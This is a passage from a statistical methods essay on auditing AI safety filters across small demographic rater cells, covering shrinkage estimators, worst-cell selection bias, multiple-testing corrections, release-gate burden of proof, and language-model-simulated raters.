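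One recommended check is to compare how well the evaluation model and a smoothed histogram of each group's own scores predict scores that neither has seen. If the histogram predicts better, the evaluator should improve the model or go back to the raw estimate. This check is sensible for a group of a few hundred people. With only four raters in a cell, the histogram would predict badly whatever the group's true scores were, so the check would rarely reject the model in the cells where the model is most likely to do harm.

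### Why a null result is inconclusive

Herlihy and colleagues also used goodness-of-fit tests to check whether adding terms to a regression improved its fit by more than chance would. Race, age and gender helped to explain differences in how often the model selected patients, its false positives and its accuracy, even after allowing for clinical features. The tests showed no differences in false negatives, but the intervals were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues attributed this to small samples rather than to the model treating all groups equally.

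None of those tests covered crossed effects, because their only interactions were between readmission and single attributes. Tests on artificial scores did cross race with age. They detected a real interaction (*p* = 0.002) and found no significant one when the true effects were additive (*p* = 0.089). But they also showed a strong interaction when the scores depended only on patients' number of diagnoses. One possible reason is that the regression used the average number of diagnoses among the sampled patients, which in a small cell can be far from the true average. A significant interaction can therefore be misleading if the model uses a poor measure of some other cause.

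In the speech-recognition experiment's analysis of separate recordings, Black men had the highest error rates, followed by Black women, White men and White women. When each speaker counted only once, race and gender each still mattered, but the evidence for an interaction between them disappeared. Herlihy and colleagues point out that an interaction may still exist.

With 105 speakers, a test could have detected only a fairly large crossed effect. If 105 raters were spread equally over four cells, with the running example's standard deviation of 0.10, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a crossed effect of 0.027. It would miss an effect of half that size about 70% of the time.

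### What changes when the data are ratings

Because a rater contributes many related verdicts, unlike a patient, who contributes one outcome, an evaluator using the lasso on ratings should give it one average per rater, as in the speaker analysis. Cross-validation also has to keep each rater's verdicts in the same fold. Otherwise, a model that closely fits one strict rater will seem to predict well, and the evaluator will shrink too little. When raters saw different items, the regression should include the mix of items as an explanatory feature.

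A cell of patients is also noisier than a cell with the same number of raters. If the model selects 20% of patients, the outcome for a single patient has a standard deviation of 0.40, four times the spread between raters in the running example. A cell of 25 patients is then about as precise as a cell of one or two raters, and a cell of four raters is as precise as one of 64 patients. An evaluator with four raters in a cell should therefore probably expect smaller gains than the large ones in small hospital cells. The predictions for rater cells may also be worse, because DICES-350's 104 raters give a much worse estimate of the effect of age or race than 5,000 patients do.

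An evaluator can repeat the experiment on ratings by taking four raters at random from each cell in DIVE, shrinking their scores, and comparing the results with the average of the cell's other raters. Each cell has about 17 other raters, so their average has a standard error of about 0.024, which the comparison has to allow for.

### MAIHDA's errors by cell size

Van Dusen and colleagues tested MAIHDA, which shrinks each cell's estimate toward its additive prediction, against a regression with a separate coefficient for every interaction. They started from the physics test scores of 5,955 American students in 20 groups defined by race, gender and whether a parent had a degree. They treated the real group averages as the truth and simulated 1,000 datasets each of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 students, then discarded 44 of the 500-student datasets because they had an empty group. Scores within each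 group had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale.

MAIHDA had the lower average error in 56 of 60 comparisons (20 groups at three sample sizes). With 500 students in total, it reduced the average error from 5.5 points to 3.8, and with 5,000 from 1.7 to 1.5. These are the results for groups of different sizes in the datasets of 500 students:

| Students in the group | Average error, full regression | Average error, MAIHDA | Bias, MAIHDA |
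|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 5.3 | −2.9 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 4.7 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

MAIHDA was about as accurate with five students as the full regression was with 20. The bias in the smallest groups came from the estimate for first-generation Black women, who were usually the smallest group. They scored higher than the separate effects of their attributes predicted, and shrinkage pulled the estimate down toward that prediction.

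The largest exception to MAIHDA's advantage was another group with a crossed effect. First-generation women who were both White and Hispanic had a true average of 35, while adding up the separate effects gives about 32 if all groups count equally. This group had about 64 students in the datasets of 5,000, yet MAIHDA's average error was 2.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the full regression. Crossed effects in the simulation had a variance of about 6.5, so the prediction had as much weight as about 62 students (400/6.5), and the group's estimate moved almost halfway to the wrong prediction.

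Van Dusen and colleagues suggest that MAIHDA lets researchers include groups of a single student without merging or erasing anyone. Such a group does appear separately in the table of results, but the student's own score would have a weight of only about 1.6% in the group's estimate, and the rest would come from other students.

### The cell that shrinkage gets wrong

If a cell of four raters has a true miss rate of 0.30 and we shrink its score toward the overall average of 0.16 as before, the raw score gets a weight of 0.39 and the estimate averages 0.215 over repeated samples. The 95% interval around that average runs from about 0.15 to 0.28, which excludes the true rate. Only about 11% of samples would give an interval containing 0.30. If the company's limit for any cell were 0.25, the raw score would exceed it in 84% of samples and the shrunken estimate in about 4%.

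Shrinkage can do this to one cell and still reduce the average error, because the other cells outnumber it. Suppose thirty cells have four raters each, and 29 have a true miss rate of 0.16 while one has 0.30. If the evaluator knows the mean and variance of these true scores, the typical errors are:

| | Raw score | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 29 ordinary cells | 0.050 | 0.011 |
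| The failing cell | 0.050 | 0.108 |
| All thirty cells together | 0.050 | 0.022 |

The overall error falls by more than half while the error for the failing cell doubles. In general, shrinkage gives a cell a larger typical error than its raw score would if the true score is further from the prediction than

√(2*τ*² + *s*²),

where *τ* is the standard deviation of true scores around their predictions and *s* is the raw score's standard error. With *τ* at 0.04 and four raters, that distance is 0.075. If true scores follow a bell curve, about 6% of cells are further away than that, or roughly two in thirty.

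Shrinking an extreme score is reasonable if the cells' true scores follow a bell curve. A true score of 0.30 would then be 3.5 standard deviations from the average, which happens about once in 2,000 cells. If four raters produce a raw score of 0.30, it is more likely that the cell's true score is closer to the average and the cell happened to recruit strict raters. But a cell may fail for a reason that applies to no other cell, such as a slur that only its members recognise. The spread among the other cells is then a poor guide to how far this one could be from the average.

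Statisticians have long known about the problem. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that James–Stein estimates do much worse than raw averages for values far from the rest. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists borrowing information "without erasing rare groups" as a recurring problem.

### Limiting how far a score can move

Efron and Morris proposed compromises between the Bayesian estimate and the raw average. One version, called limited translation, shrinks as usual but caps how far a score can move. With a cap of one standard error, the score for the four-rater cell with a true miss rate of 0.30 would average 0.252 instead of 0.215, and its typical error would fall from 0.088 to 0.067. The raw score would still be more accurate for this failing cell. If cells do follow the bell curve, the cap raises the typical error over all of them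 only slightly, from 0.031 to 0.033.

The lasso's error also stays bounded as a cell gets more unusual, because the lasso subtracts a fixed amount from a large deviation, as *The Risk of Machine Learning* (2017) describes. Ridge regression, another common method, shrinks all deviations by the same proportion, so its error keeps growing. In the regression for patients, the penalty on a cell's own coefficient subtracts up to *λσ<sub>a</sub>*²/2. That maximum is 25 times as large for a cell of four as for one of 100, so the bound on the error is loosest in the smallest cells.

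A Bayesian model can instead use a prior with heavier tails than the bell curve, which makes an occasional extreme cell plausible. *Prediction risk for the horseshoe regression* (2016) describes one such prior, the horseshoe, which pulls most effects strongly toward zero but changes large ones little.

Heavier tails help less than one might hope when a cell has only four raters. Suppose nine tenths of cells have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.03 around the average, and the other tenth have one of 0.09. The overall standard deviation is still about 0.04. For a raw score of 0.30, the two priors give these results:

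| Raters in the cell | Bell curve | Heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.215 (0.15 to 0.28) | 0.219 (0.15 to 0.33) |
| 25 | 0.272 | 0.292 |

With 25 raters, there is enough data to identify the cell as unusual, so the model shrinks its score only a little. With four, the scores could also come from an ordinary cell with strict raters, so the estimate hardly changes. The interval does widen to include 0.30, which better reflects the uncertainty. But thirty raw scores from small cells contain little information about how heavy the tails are, so the evaluator has to assume a tail weight.

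### Better predictions

Shrinkage does less damage when the prediction is close to the truth. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers each. The typical error of the raw scores was 0.082, and shrinking them toward a common mean barely reduced it. The error fell to 0.061 when they used earlier models' success rate on each question to improve both the raw scores and the predictions, and to 0.059 when they grouped related tasks.

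The hospital test found a large gain from shrinkage toward a mean, so the two results seem to conflict. They probably differ because accuracy varies much more between types of task than the hospital model's performance varied between groups of patients. When true scores differ widely, the formula gives raw scores a high weight, so it changes them little.

Better predictions for rater cells could come from an earlier study of the same groups or from the additive model. But predictions that are better on average can make the estimate for an exceptional cell worse. For a four-rater cell with a true miss rate of 0.30, shrinking toward the overall mean gives an average estimate of 0.215. If additive predictions reduce *τ* from 0.04 to 0.02, the weight of the cell's raw score falls from 0.39 to 0.14. When the additive prediction is 0.25, the estimate averages 0.257, a clear improvement. When the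 additive prediction is only 0.18 because most of the failure is a crossed effect, the estimate averages 0.197, which is worse than shrinking toward the overall mean.

Kawano and colleagues also developed a cross-validation score for choosing between raw and shrunken estimates. They tried it on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which users rated the replies, and in their worked example it ranked seven methods correctly. The score averages errors over all groups, weighted in this case by the number of replies, so a method can score well even if it fails badly in one small group.

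Synthetic test data carry a similar risk. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, trained a generator on the whole test set and used it to create extra data for small groups. This gave more accurate estimates of a model's performance than the real data alone. But the generator learns partly from people outside the group, so the data it creates for a failing group may reproduce the patterns of other groups.

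### Dynamic borrowing

Another response is to use the data to determine which effects the groups share. Yavuz and Kaplan developed such a method, dynamic borrowing, for school test scores. It estimates a separate variance across states for each effect, such as the gap between two ethnic groups. A state's estimate moves strongly toward the common value if the gap is similar everywhere, but stays mostly unchanged if the gap varies a lot.

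They simulated American eighth-graders' mathematics scores and compared dynamic borrowing with a standard model in which states can differ only in their overall level. In ten states chosen for being unlike the others, the standard model's 95% intervals contained the true group average only 50% of the time. For Asian students in Alaska the figure was 2%. Dynamic borrowing's intervals contained the truth 93% of the time, but its estimates were not always closer. Average errors in those states, on a scale where students have a standard deviation of 40 points, were:

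| Students in the group | Standard model | Dynamic borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| More than 3, up to 10 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| More than 10, up to 30 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| More than 30 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Most cells in DICES-350 would be in the first two rows, where dynamic borrowing had at least twice the error of the standard model. The standard model did well there partly because the simulation placed the true averages of the smallest groups near the overall mean. The test therefore provides little evidence about tiny groups whose true averages are far from that mean.

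Yavuz and Kaplan used real test scores from 78 countries to compare both models with ordinary survey estimates for native students and two groups of immigrants. In groups of 30 students or fewer, dynamic borrowing's intervals overlapped the survey intervals 97% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. The standard model's intervals were about 6 points wide even for groups with a handful of students, which is implausibly precise. An ordinary multilevel model that let every effect vary by country did almost as well as dynamic borrowing, so this flexibility, rather than the special prior, explains most of the improvement.

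These results do not show that dynamic borrowing beats MAIHDA, because MAIHDA has a term for each cell and the standard model does not. An evaluator could combine the two methods by giving gender-by-ethnicity effects one variance and age-by-ethnicity effects another. Data from 78 countries are enough to estimate such variances well, but data from five ethnic groups are not, so the prior would largely determine how much to shrink.

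### Showing both scores and recruiting where they disagree

The simplest protection against hiding a failing cell is to publish the raw score next to the shrunken one. For a four-rater cell with a raw score of 0.30, the report would give the number of raters, the raw score with its interval (0.20 to 0.40 if the evaluator estimates the spread from all cells), the prediction of 0.16, and the shrunken estimate of 0.215 with its interval. Readers can then see that the shrunken estimate comes mostly from other cells.

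The gap between the two scores can also guide recruitment, because it is large only when a cell is both small and far from its prediction, which is where a few more raters would be most informative. If the true miss rate is 0.30, the cell needs about 14 raters in total before the typical shrunken interval includes that rate.

The evaluator should also score the new raters separately, because a cell chosen for its high raw score probably had somewhat strict raters the first time. A score from ten new raters would have a standard error of about 0.032, small enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0.16 in most samples.

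An evaluator who uses the gap to guide recruitment will miss some failing cells. About 5% of the time, four raters from the cell at 0.30 would have a raw score below 0.22, and the two scores would then differ by less than 0.04. A cell with no raters has no raw score to compare with its prediction, so the evaluator has to add it to the recruitment list separately.

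## Naming the worst cell without being misled by noise

The cell with the highest raw miss rate usually looks worse than it is, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be one that chance pushed up. Suppose the running example has thirty cells, all with a true miss rate of 0.16. With 25 raters per cell, a raw score has a standard error of 0.02, and the highest of the thirty averages about 0.20. With four raters per cell, the standard error is 0.05, and the highest averages about 0.26. An evaluator would report a worst cell 4 or 10 percentage points above the average, even though all thirty cells have the same true miss rate.

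### Why the worst score rises as attributes are added

When all cells are alike, the highest raw score averages

*true miss rate* + *c<sub>K</sub>* × *σ*/√*n*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation between raters, *n* is the number of raters per cell and *c<sub>K</sub>* is the average highest of *K* draws from a standard bell curve. Crossing another attribute raises *c<sub>K</sub>* and lowers *n*. With 750 raters who all come from the same population, the worst score gets steadily worse:

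| Attributes crossed | Cells | Raters per cell | Average highest raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 375 | 0.163 |
| Gender, ethnicity | 10 | 75 | 0.178 |
| Gender, ethnicity, age | 30 | 25 | 0.201 |
| Gender, ethnicity, age, education | 120 | about 6 | 0.263 |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same pattern when they simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. They tested six common summaries of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All six were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. An attribute with many values can therefore seem to matter more than one with few, even if the true differences are the same.

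The usual bootstrap does not fix this. Resampling raters adds more sampling error to scores that already contain some. For thirty identical cells of 25 raters, the highest score in a resampled dataset averages about 0.217, which is further from 0.16 than the original 0.201. In Lum and colleagues' simulations with equal true performance, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value. Their corrected version, which subtracts both rounds of error, contained it more than 99% of the time.

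When cells differ in size, the smallest ones tend to rank at the top and bottom. Suppose ten cells have 4 raters each, ten have 25 and ten have 100, all with identical true scores. The highest raw score comes from a four-rater cell about 94% of the time, and so does the lowest. This is a particular problem for the min–max ratio, which *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes as a measure of disparity. The ratio divides the lowest subgroup score by the highest, so 1 means equality. Thirty cells with identical true scores would give a ratio of roughly 0.6 with 25 raters each and 0.2 with four.

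Real differences between cells reduce the problem but do not remove it. If true miss rates have a standard deviation of 0.04 and each of thirty cells has four raters, the highest raw miss rate averages 0.29. The cell with that raw rate has a true miss rate of 0.21 on average, while the true rate of the worst cell averages 0.24. An evaluator who reports the highest raw rate therefore overstates that cell's miss rate and often names the wrong cell.

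### Fixing the list of cells in advance

Prabhakaran and colleagues limited the number of crossings they explored to reduce the risk of p-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting those that turn out significant. They also marked which results were significant before correcting for the number of tests and which remained significant afterward.

Of the ten cells of gender and ethnicity in DICES-350, five had a significant group association index before correction and one did afterwards. The test is lenient enough that about one cell in ten would pass by chance. Five is well above that, so some of these cells probably differ from random groups, but the evidence for any particular cell is much weaker. In D3, the 41 raters who gave a gender other than man or woman had an index of 2.172, one of the highest in the study. The text lists this result among those that survived correction,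 but the table marks it as significant only before correction.

Limiting the crossings can miss one that matters. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test ethnicity with age in DICES-350, and that was the crossing that stood out in DIVE. An evaluator can test more crossings by listing the cells before seeing any ratings, because readers then know how many tests the correction has to cover. Someone who looks at all 71 groups that three attributes can form, then reports the most striking ten, has to correct for 71. The list should also include cells that may turn out to be tiny, so that nobody can later drop an inconvenient one.

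### Correcting for the number of tests

Take an invented study with eight cells and an overall miss rate of 0.16. Each *p*-value below is the probability of a score at least that far from 0.16, in either direction, if the cell's true miss rate were 0.16:

| Cell | Raters | Raw miss rate | *p*-value | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 0.21 | under 0.001 | 0.006 |
| F | 100 | 0.13 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
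| B | 10 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| A | 4 | 0.28 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| E | 100 | 0.14 | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| H | 4 | 0.07 | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| G | 25 | 0.13 | 0.134 | 0.044 |
| D | 25 | 0.15 | 0.617 | 0.050 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to subgroups, sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. The cutoff for the *k*th of *m* values is *kα*/*m*, here 0.05*k*/8. The evaluator finds the last row where the *p*-value is no higher than its cutoff, then flags that cell and every cell above it. This flags C, F, B and A, with F flagged for being unusually lenient. An uncorrected test would also have flagged E.

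The procedure limits the expected share of false flags among all flags to 5%. The stricter Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false flag by applying the first cutoff, 0.006, to every cell, and A would no longer be flagged. A's result also depends on the assumption that raters vary equally in every cell. If the evaluator estimated the spread from A's own four raters and again got 0.10, A's *p*-value would be about 0.10.

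Simultaneous intervals also show how large each difference could be. They are wide enough that, in 95% of studies, every interval contains its cell's true score. With eight cells, each interval extends 2.73 standard errors on either side of the cell's score instead of 1.96, so cell A's interval runs from 0.14 to 0.42 and cell C's from 0.18 to 0.24. With thirty cells, the multiplier is 3.14, and a four-rater cell would need a raw score above 0.317 for its interval to exclude the average.

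Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use both kinds of protection. To certify that a model performs adequately for a group, they use simultaneous bounds, which they calculate by bootstrapping the largest error across all groups. They adjust the errors for group size because a single margin wide enough for the smallest groups would be far too wide for the others. To flag groups with poor performance, they limit only the share of flags that are false, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. In an audit of the COMPAS data, they examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate appeared to be more than 5 percentage points above average, with the share of false flags limited to 10%.

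That 5-point margin matters because a test for any difference from average flags large cells more easily. Cell C has by far the smallest *p*-value in the invented table, but it is only 5 points above average. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, recommend testing whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance chosen beforehand. With a tolerance of 5 points, none of the eight cells is significantly too high.

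Tang and colleagues also distinguish formally declaring a violation from screening for possible problems, where missing a real violation may be worse than raising a false alarm. The distinction is useful, but their screening tests are needlessly complicated. One component compares two random halves of the same group. This comparison can't show whether the group differs from others, yet it alone raises an alarm about 5% of the time. With their settings, the more sensitive of the two tests has a 12.6% chance of flagging a large group exactly at the tolerance. An ordinary one-sided test at a 12.6% significance level would detect more real violations.

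### The probability that a cell is the worst

An evaluator with a Bayesian model can directly estimate how likely each cell is to be the worst. The model generates thousands of plausible sets of true scores, and the evaluator counts how often each cell has the highest score. In the invented table, suppose true scores follow a bell curve centered on 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Cell B then has about a 46% chance of being the worst, A 33% and C 21%, so naming B alone would more likely than not be a mistake.

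As long as the assumed spread is about right, the evaluator does not need to correct these probabilities for the number of cells, because the model has already shrunk the extreme scores. The same draws also estimate the worst true miss rate, whichever cell has it. That rate averages about 0.23 across the draws, higher than any single cell's shrunken score, because several cells could be well above their estimates.

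For most decisions, it is more useful to know how likely each cell is to exceed a limit that matters than to know which cell is worst. Some cell is always the worst, even if the cells differ by only a tenth of a point. If the limit is 0.25, the probability of exceeding it is about 8% for A, 8% for B and practically zero for C. The probability that at least one cell exceeds it is about 16%. These figures depend on the prior, and as the previous section explained, a bell-curve prior can shrink the estimate for a truly exceptional cell too far.

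### Testing the candidate on fresh raters

The simplest protection against the selection effect is to recruit new raters for the suspected worst cell and score them separately. This also leaves only one test to run. With ten new raters, a miss rate above 0.22 is significantly higher than 0.16, whereas simultaneous intervals for thirty cells would require 0.26. If the cell's true miss rate is 0.25, the single test detects the problem about 81% of the time, compared with about 39% for the simultaneous intervals.

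*SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier performs unusually, does something similar with existing data. It searches for groups in one part of the dataset and tests them in another, comparing each with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance. Because it tests several groups, it still corrects for the number of tests, using a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows for overlapping groups. Applying this to ratings would mean splitting the raters, which would leave too few in small cells, so recruiting new raters is usually better.

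### The resolution limit

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds significance into the score. The paper defines the resolution limit as the point where groups are so small that the uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) uses the term for the smallest disparity that the size-adaptive test can detect in a group of a given size.

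*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses a measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval for a group's disparity. If the interval contains zero, the excess is zero. For example, a cell that is 9 points above average, with a 95% interval from 3 to 15 points, has a significant excess of 3 points. Unlike a yes-or-no test, the measure distinguishes a barely significant disparity from a large one. The paper averages it over all groups but does not widen the intervals to account for the number of groups, so one or two of thirty identical cells would have a positive excess by chance.

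The paper also describes a training method, SAFER, that penalises a model mainly for disparities too large to be noise. The paper compares SAFER with other methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit and health coverage, using only settings that at least halved the average significant excess. SAFER had the lowest prediction error on all five, by a clear margin on the income data and a negligible one on German credit data. The comparison favours SAFER somewhat, because its training penalty approximates the measure used to judge it.

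An experiment on the German credit data shows that acting on noise can make a model's predictions worse. The data had about 31 groups, and on average only 0.3 of them had a significant disparity after correction. When the penalty applied to disparities whether or not they were significant, increasing its weight raised the prediction error (log loss) from 0.53 to 0.69, about the error of a model that gives everyone a 50% chance. When the penalty used a significance threshold, the error stayed near 0.53 at the same weight. On the reoffending data, where most groups had significant disparities, removing the threshold made no difference.

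In simulated data with large and small groups, a penalty that ignored significance reduced the disparity in the smallest groups by 9.0 points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new data. Most of the apparent improvement came from fitting the particular people in the training set.

### Excusing a real harm

Requiring significance protects against disparities that are only noise, but it also makes real disparities in small groups easy to miss. In the same paper, the test detected a planted 15-point disparity about 9% of the time when a group had five relevant cases, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. Rater cells have the same problem. Suppose one of thirty cells has a true miss rate of 0.25. Its simultaneous interval excludes the average about 91% of the time if it has 25 raters, but only 9% of the time if it has four. A report based on significant excess would usually give the four-rater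 cell a zero, the same as a cell with no problem.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fairness standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups and should not discourage anyone from collecting data. A rule that acts only on statistically significant disparities can fail both requirements. Minority cells tend to be small, so their disparities are less likely to reach significance, and a company could pass more easily by recruiting fewer raters from them.

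An evaluator can set the burden of proof in two ways. An "optimist" presumes that a system is fair until the data show that some group falls below the required performance. A "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the data show that every group meets the requirement. Doubt about a small cell therefore favors the developer under the optimist's rule and the cell under the pessimist's.

The pessimist's rule, which requires every cell's one-sided 95% upper bound to be below the limit, can be very demanding. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and a filter has a true miss rate of 0.16 in all thirty cells. The filter passes about 94% of the time with 25 raters per cell and practically never with four. The rule needs no correction for the number of cells, because a cell whose true miss rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The rule encourages recruiting more raters, but it also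 encourages leaving small cells off the list, which is another reason to fix the list beforehand.

Which error is worse depends on what the evaluator would do next. If a group's bad score is only noise, recruiting ten more raters wastes a little money, while retuning a filter to improve the score may block harmless replies for everyone and take time away from fixing a real failure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a disparity that is not significant as unresolved, not as absent. It also suggests looking for other kinds of evidence when a group is too small to test. With four raters, an evaluator can read the replies that all four flagged, and finding a slur that other raters missed would be a good reason to act even if the disparity is not significant.

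### Choosing a score for the decision

The three ways of scoring the invented table each name a different worst cell, shown in bold:

| Cell | Raters | Raw score | Shrunken score | Significant excess over 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | **0.28** | 0.207 | 0.022 |
| B | 10 | 0.25 | **0.215** | 0.028 |
| C | 100 | 0.21 | 0.207 | **0.030** |
| D to H | 4 to 100 | 0.15 or less | 0.152 or less | 0 |

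The significant excess here uses ordinary 95% intervals and counts only scores above the average. Simultaneous intervals would lower it to 0 for A, 0.004 for B and 0.023 for C, which would make C's lead much clearer.

Raw scores work well for finding possible problems. They rank A and B highest, the only two cells with a realistic chance of exceeding 0.25, and following up costs little. The evaluator should list several cells with their rater counts and recruit more people for those at the top. Significant excess is less useful here because it highlights C, the cell the evaluator already knows most about.

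A release gate needs intervals. If a company blocked any filter whose highest raw score was over 0.25, it would block a filter with a true miss rate of 0.16 in all thirty cells about two thirds of the time, given four raters per cell. Shrunken scores can cause the opposite error by bringing a failing small cell under the limit. A positive significant excess is enough evidence to declare a violation, but a zero is not enough to justify release. Before releasing a filter, the company should check the upper ends of the intervals. In the invented table, no cell is significantly above 0.25, so the optimist would release the filter. The pessimist would wait for more raters in A and B, whose one-sided upper bounds are 0.36 and 0.30.

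Shrunken scores are usually the best of the three for comparing two models, especially if one model has fewer raters. Suppose two filters have the same true miss rate in all thirty cells, but one has 25 raters per cell and the other has four. Their highest raw scores would average 0.201 and 0.262, so the second would look much worse. Shrinking with the same assumed spread of 0.04 gives averages of 0.193 and 0.200. Significant excess could make the filter with fewer raters look better, because its intervals are wider.

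Shrinkage leaves some bias in the comparison, which now favours the filter with fewer raters. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest shrunken scores average 0.233 with 25 raters and 0.211 with four. Comparing the filters' worst true scores in each draw from a Bayesian model avoids this bias if the prior is right. Having the same people rate both filters is better still, because a strict rater then affects both scores. If raters' miss rates on the two filters have a correlation of 0.8 within a cell, the difference between the filters' scores in that cell has a standard error of 0.032 with four shared raters, compared with 0.071 with four separate raters for each filter.

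A worst-group comparison can change which model an evaluator chooses. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, into four groups by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strongest overall but did much worse in some languages. Choosing at random among four models, with suitable probabilities, gave a better guaranteed win rate in the worst group. Four groups leave little room for selection effects. Applying the same method to thirty small cells would risk choosing models to suit whichever cell looked worst by chance, unless the calculation also allowed for uncertainty in each cell's preferences.

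## Filling small cells with ratings predicted by a language model

An evaluator who can't recruit enough people for a cell could use a language model to predict the missing ratings. The evaluator gives the model a profile, such as a Black woman aged 18 to 27, and the model predicts how that person would rate each reply. Developers can also train a model on existing ratings and the raters' attributes. Simulated raters cost little, so every cell could have a thousand.

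However, those thousand raters all come from one model, so averaging them removes the randomness in its answers but not its bias. If the simulated score is 0.08 too low, adding more simulated raters will leave it 0.08 too low while making the interval so narrow that the score looks certain.

Human scores from small cells are inaccurate too. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) weighs bias against variance to work out when a model can predict a group's average judgement better than human annotators. In the running example, the raw score from four raters has a typical error of 0.05, so a model with a bias of 0.03 would be more accurate. With 25 raters, the typical error is 0.02, and the human score would be more accurate. But the evaluator needs human ratings from the cell to find out how biased the model is.

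Evaluators can replace a cell's human ratings with simulated ones, but the score then depends on the model predicting that cell's ratings correctly. They can also combine the two, using the cell's few human ratings to correct the model's predictions.

### Ranking images as a cell would

Rastogi and colleagues tested replacing human ratings in DIVE with those of a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model that accepts both images and text. The model received the human raters' instructions, with or without a gender, age band and ethnicity. For each of the 30 cells, they compared the model's scores with the human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both put every pair of images in the same order and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

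Tau averaged 0.23 with the demographic profile and 0.024 without it. Ignoring ties, the model ordered about 62% of pairs as the raters did with the profile and 51% without it. Adding example ratings made almost no difference. Rastogi and colleagues call the model's ability low overall, but the human data also limit tau: each image has only about one rating per cell, so even a perfect prediction of a cell's average would have a tau well below 1.

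The test used crossed cells, but the published results are averages by single attribute, ranging from 0.22 to 0.25. The gain may not come from knowledge of the groups. Without a profile, the model could barely tell more harmful images from less harmful ones, so mentioning any kind of person might have helped. Giving the model the wrong cell's profile would test this. Tau also ignores how high the scores are, so a model could rank images well but rate them all too harshly, making its miss rate useless.

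### Profiles that move a model away from the group

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how intimate, offensive or polite a text was on a five-point scale. The team compared the probabilities a model gave to the five answers with the ratings from a demographic group, using the score

1 − *distance* / 4,

where *distance* is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. They tested profiles with one attribute and with two, so the results cover crossed cells such as Black women, but nothing narrower.

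Giving a Black rater's profile to models tuned to follow instructions made their ratings less similar to Black raters' ratings, by 0.033. The largest loss was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness, which is equivalent to putting another 35% of the probability one step on the rating scale away from where it should be. Without this tuning, models' ratings became more similar to every group's when they were given that group's profile. Larger models did not respond better to profiles than smaller ones, and presenting the profile as an interview made the losses slightly larger.

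The next table shows how far each group's offensiveness ratings were from the average of all annotators, and how far its profile moved the tuned models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Actual difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Black men | +0.061 | +0.063 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 |

Black men and Black women rated equally severely, but the profile for Black women raised the models' ratings by 0.041 more than the profile for Black men did. An evaluator who filled both cells this way would report a gender difference that the human ratings do not show. The shift for Black men was about the right size, but their profile also reduced the similarity on offensiveness, probably because the models' ratings were already too high. The human figures for the two crossed groups are uncertain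 because they come from fewer annotators. The study left out the largest proprietary models, which might do better.

Xu and colleagues got more favourable results when they gave four models demographic profiles and compared the models' errors with those from always guessing a dataset's mean rating. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, was more accurate than that guess on three of five datasets but less accurate on politeness and on doctors' communication with patients. Its largest advantage was on DICES-350, where its average error on a three-point scale was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the mean. The mean is a weak baseline there because most ratings are at the ends of the scale. Always guessing the median instead never gives a higher average absolute error.

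Xu and colleagues found that errors were generally no larger for minority groups. This is consistent with the losses that Occhipinti and colleagues measured, because a model can have similar errors for all groups even if the profiles make some of its ratings worse. Xu and colleagues also added simulated ratings to the training data for their own network, which helped on DICES-350 and on offensiveness but not on doctors' communication. They recommend never replacing diverse human judgements with simulated ratings in such personal tasks.

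### Simulated people and simple baselines

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) examined whether simulated people resemble real ones in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They used six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They defined cells by combining up to eight attributes, and each cell contained at least 100 people.

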